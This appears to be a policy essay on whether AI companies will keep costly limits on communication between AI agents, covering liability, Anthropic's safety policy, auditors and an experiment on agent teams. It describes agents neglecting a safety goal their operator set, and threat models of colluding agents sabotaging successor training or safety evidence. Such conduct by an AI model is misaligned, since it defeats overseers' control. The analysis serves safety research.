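Companies have kept some safeguards that they could afford. Anthropic (2026) reports that its protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, in force since May 2025, came at a reasonable cost. It also says its first safety policy, from September 2023, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had hoped for such a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards.

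The argument from self-interest works best for errors that a firm or its customers notice. Agents with a shared aim could pursue it while still doing good work, and the firm would then see no sign of it in their success rate. A firm that cared only about performance would therefore keep the parts of a limit that save money and neglect the rest. For example, it might forbid messages between workers but let every agent read a shared guide, as Cursor does.

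### Why costly limits might not

A firm that limits communication to improve performance has no commercial reason to keep the limit once open communication works better. Leike's warning that competitive markets punish large taxes would then apply. Anthropic already expects coordinated agents to outperform independent ones at finding security flaws, and it has enabled messages between Claude Code sessions by default. The tax would grow if agents became better at sharing what they know. Firms will plausibly loosen their limits as models learn to cooperate, though this is an inference from these facts.

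The formula also suggests that firms would make exceptions. A company could limit communication among its agents on routine work, where each task is worth little, and let them communicate freely on its most valuable projects. At an AI company, those projects would probably include research on the next model.

Such exceptions would matter a great deal for safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the near-term risk of sabotage by AI systems will probably apply mainly to systems that major AI companies use extensively in their own work. These systems could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety. A group of agents with an unwanted aim could therefore do far more damage inside an AI company than in an office that uses agents for routine tasks such as sorting email.

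A careful company would consider this danger and might impose its strictest limits on these projects. But the company would get most of the benefits of a faster project, while much of the harm could fall on other people. Its self-interest is therefore a weak protection unless something makes it bear more of the harm.

### Liability and customers

Legal liability would change the formula by adding the harm avoided to the cost saved:

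V < (cost saved + harm avoided that the firm would pay for) / (success rate lost)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the open team causes $1 million of damage once in every 100,000 tasks, an average of $10 per task. If the limit halves this, it avoids $5 of damage per task.

| Share of the damage the firm pays | Break-even value |
|---|---|
| None | $25 |
| One tenth | $37.50 |
| All | $150 |

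Full liability makes the limit worthwhile for tasks worth six times as much as before, but the firm would still lift the limit on a $500 task. It would keep the limit on that task only if doing so spared it more than $19 of damage. Liability also has less effect if a firm expects to escape detection or would go bankrupt before it could pay.

The damage may come from the model that agents share rather than from the links among them. Agents that run on the same model can make the same choice without communicating. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate code branches the same name. If a shared aim arose this way, cutting the links would prevent less harm, so liability would give firms less reason to cut them.

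Penalties for breaking cartel laws can be very large. Idowu and colleagues cite the European Commission's fine of 2.93 billion euros on a group of truck makers for coordinating prices. In an Australian case, two former chief executives received personal fines and five-year bans on managing companies. Such penalties are meant to make collusion less profitable than obeying the law.

Applying them to AI agents is harder because investigators may be unable to tell which part of a system caused the coordination. Idowu and colleagues also worry about punishing companies for behavior they didn't program. A rule that made firms responsible for maintaining a stated limit would avoid some of this difficulty, because investigators could check whether a firm had closed the channels it promised to close without establishing what the agents intended.

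Customers could also demand limits, particularly if an agent's mistakes would harm them directly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that in many settings consistent success over repeated trials matters more than what a system can do under given conditions. A bank might therefore accept a slightly less capable team in return for more consistent results. But a customer usually sees the finished work and the price, and cannot check which agents exchanged messages. Customers also have little reason to pay for protecting people outside the transaction.

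### Anthropic's change of policy

The best-known test of a burdensome voluntary commitment concerns pausing AI development rather than limiting communication. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

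Competition was one of the main reasons Anthropic relaxed its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so the prospect of competition was enough to change the policy.

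The company also gave as reasons that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that government action had been slow, and that some of the strongest protections may be impossible for one company to provide. A limit on communication is easier to define and requires a company to give up far less than a pause does, so Anthropic's decision does not mean that a small capability tax would be unacceptable.

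The new policy still contains promises that depend on what rivals do:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic will match their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own models if necessary.
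- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay its models.

The last promise could help a limit on communication spread from one company to another if companies lose little by adopting it. It would do little to spread a limit that causes large losses, because a company that loses more than its rival could say that the losses are not comparable. The policy also allows Anthropic to pause in other circumstances, at its own discretion.

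Anthropic's experience therefore supports both sides. It has kept protections whose burden it considers reasonable, but has made its most burdensome commitments depend on what its competitors do. A limit with a tax close to zero resembles the protections it kept, while one that lost a large share of successes on valuable work would resemble the conditional commitments.

### Outside auditors

Auditors could make firms' promises easier to trust by checking whether firms keep them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large technology companies signed in September 2026, calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Basu describes it as industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

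The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House announced several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
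| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These commitments are more specific than the original accord, but they remain voluntary, and the deadlines only require companies to start, with no date set for the auditors to finish. Hiring an auditor costs a large company very little compared with slowing its products, so meeting the December deadline would be weak evidence that the company would accept a substantial capability tax.

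The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This goal concerns access to systems rather than messages between agents, but a company could limit communication between agents to meet it, and an auditor could ask which agents can reach one another.

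An auditor checking such a limit would need a list of the permitted channels and records of what passed through them, including shared files. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI-development activities and to have AI search them for concerning behavior by people and AI systems. Such records would make an audit possible, but the auditor would also have to confirm that they were complete.

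Auditors might also investigate after something goes wrong. METR, which evaluates AI systems, wants independent researchers to examine whether instances of a model colluded and whether the model's training caused the behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A company could deploy a new generation of agents in that time, so regular checks of the communication channels would also be useful.

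### Rules that apply to everyone

If every company had to observe the same limit, none would lose customers to a rival that ignored it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for common rules "that are enforced uniformly and fairly". She considers relying only on more secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. Her main concern is that models should not be inclined to cheat, so her argument supports common standards more than any particular limit on links between agents.

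California, New York and the European Union have begun to require some developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic notes. A company could include limits on communication among agents in its framework, which would make them harder to abandon quietly. How easily it could still change them would depend on the law and the wording of its commitment.

Existing documents address communication among agents in different ways:

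- For AI systems with access to sensitive assets, Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations include internal compartmentalization, restrictions and code review. Compartmentalization could include closing channels between agents, but the recommendation doesn't mention their messages.
- Claude Code's rules for messages between agents restrict what a message can do but leave the channel open.
- Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, has drawn criticism on this subject. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that it "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication".
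- The Australian government funded the framework by Reid and colleagues, which deals directly with failures that arise when agents interact. It offers guidance to companies and policymakers and makes no policy recommendations.

Reid and colleagues also explain why a limit becomes harder to enforce as agents spread. A company that runs every agent in a system can decide which of them may communicate. It loses that power when its agents work with those of suppliers and customers on a shared platform, where the participants have to agree on rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. There are some gaps in coordination that neither individual companies nor voluntary coalitions can close.

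A common rule would also need to define the limit carefully. A cap on the number of links would treat a star and a ring network almost alike, despite their different risks, and would not cover what agents learn from shared files. A rule that required companies to record and justify the channels they open would be easier to adapt to different kinds of work, but it would rely more on the companies' judgment, which common rules are meant to avoid.

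### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Companies will be less willing to limit communication if less burdensome measures achieve the same purpose. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several such measures on teams of Claude agents. Depending on the task, the teams were consistently or frequently less safe than a single agent running the same model, even though nobody had given the agents conflicting goals.

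In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis.

No program could meet both the safety goal and the budget, so the agents had to choose between them. Even a perfect program could treat only 14 patients within the budget, half of all the patients with sepsis. Treating the 27 patients needed for the safety goal would raise the average cost to $1,445.

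Sparse communication did not make the standard teams safe. Each had a manager and eight coders, who shared a workspace and communicated only through the manager. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models.

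The researchers then changed the team in several ways. The table gives each change's estimated gain over the standard team in the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over five models.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Replace the team with a single agent | 24.1 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 |
| Name one coder as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Have the manager write a safety specification | 15.2 |
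| Use both a safety lead and a specification | 31.8 |

The most reliable solution combined a safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file to fix a problem, with a specification that told all the coders what the finished system had to achieve. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant, though the chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

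Diffusion of responsibility explains much of the gap. Agents that each worked on one part of the program were less likely to test the whole program or to repair a harmful result when they found one. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, 84% of the difference between the single agent and the team disappeared.

Further tests gave similar but less clear results. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, the safety lead and specification together brought teams close to the single agent's safety score for four of the five models, but the Opus 4.6 team remained 8 points behind. When teams using Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, adding only an independent ethics lead raised their ethics score above the single agent's.

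A safety lead leaves every useful link in place, so it avoids the capability tax of cutting them. In the sepsis task, it still costs the hospital money, because catching more cases means treating more patients. A company under pressure to cut costs might weaken the safety lead's instructions for the same reason it might drop a limit on communication.

The measure also addresses a different danger, because the agents in these tests neglected a goal their operator had given them. Limits on communication are meant to stop agents from adopting a goal that nobody gave them. A safety lead might notice such a goal, but it runs on the same model as its teammates and reads their work, so it could come to share the goal. Its power to change any file would then make it more dangerous than an ordinary worker.

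Operators could also leave channels open and close them only after detecting misconduct, which Idowu and colleagues list among the possible sanctions for AI agents. This would not reduce performance while the agents behaved well, but operators would have to distinguish harmful coordination from useful teamwork. If the agents had already adopted a shared aim by then, closing the channels would stop them from discussing it but would not remove it.
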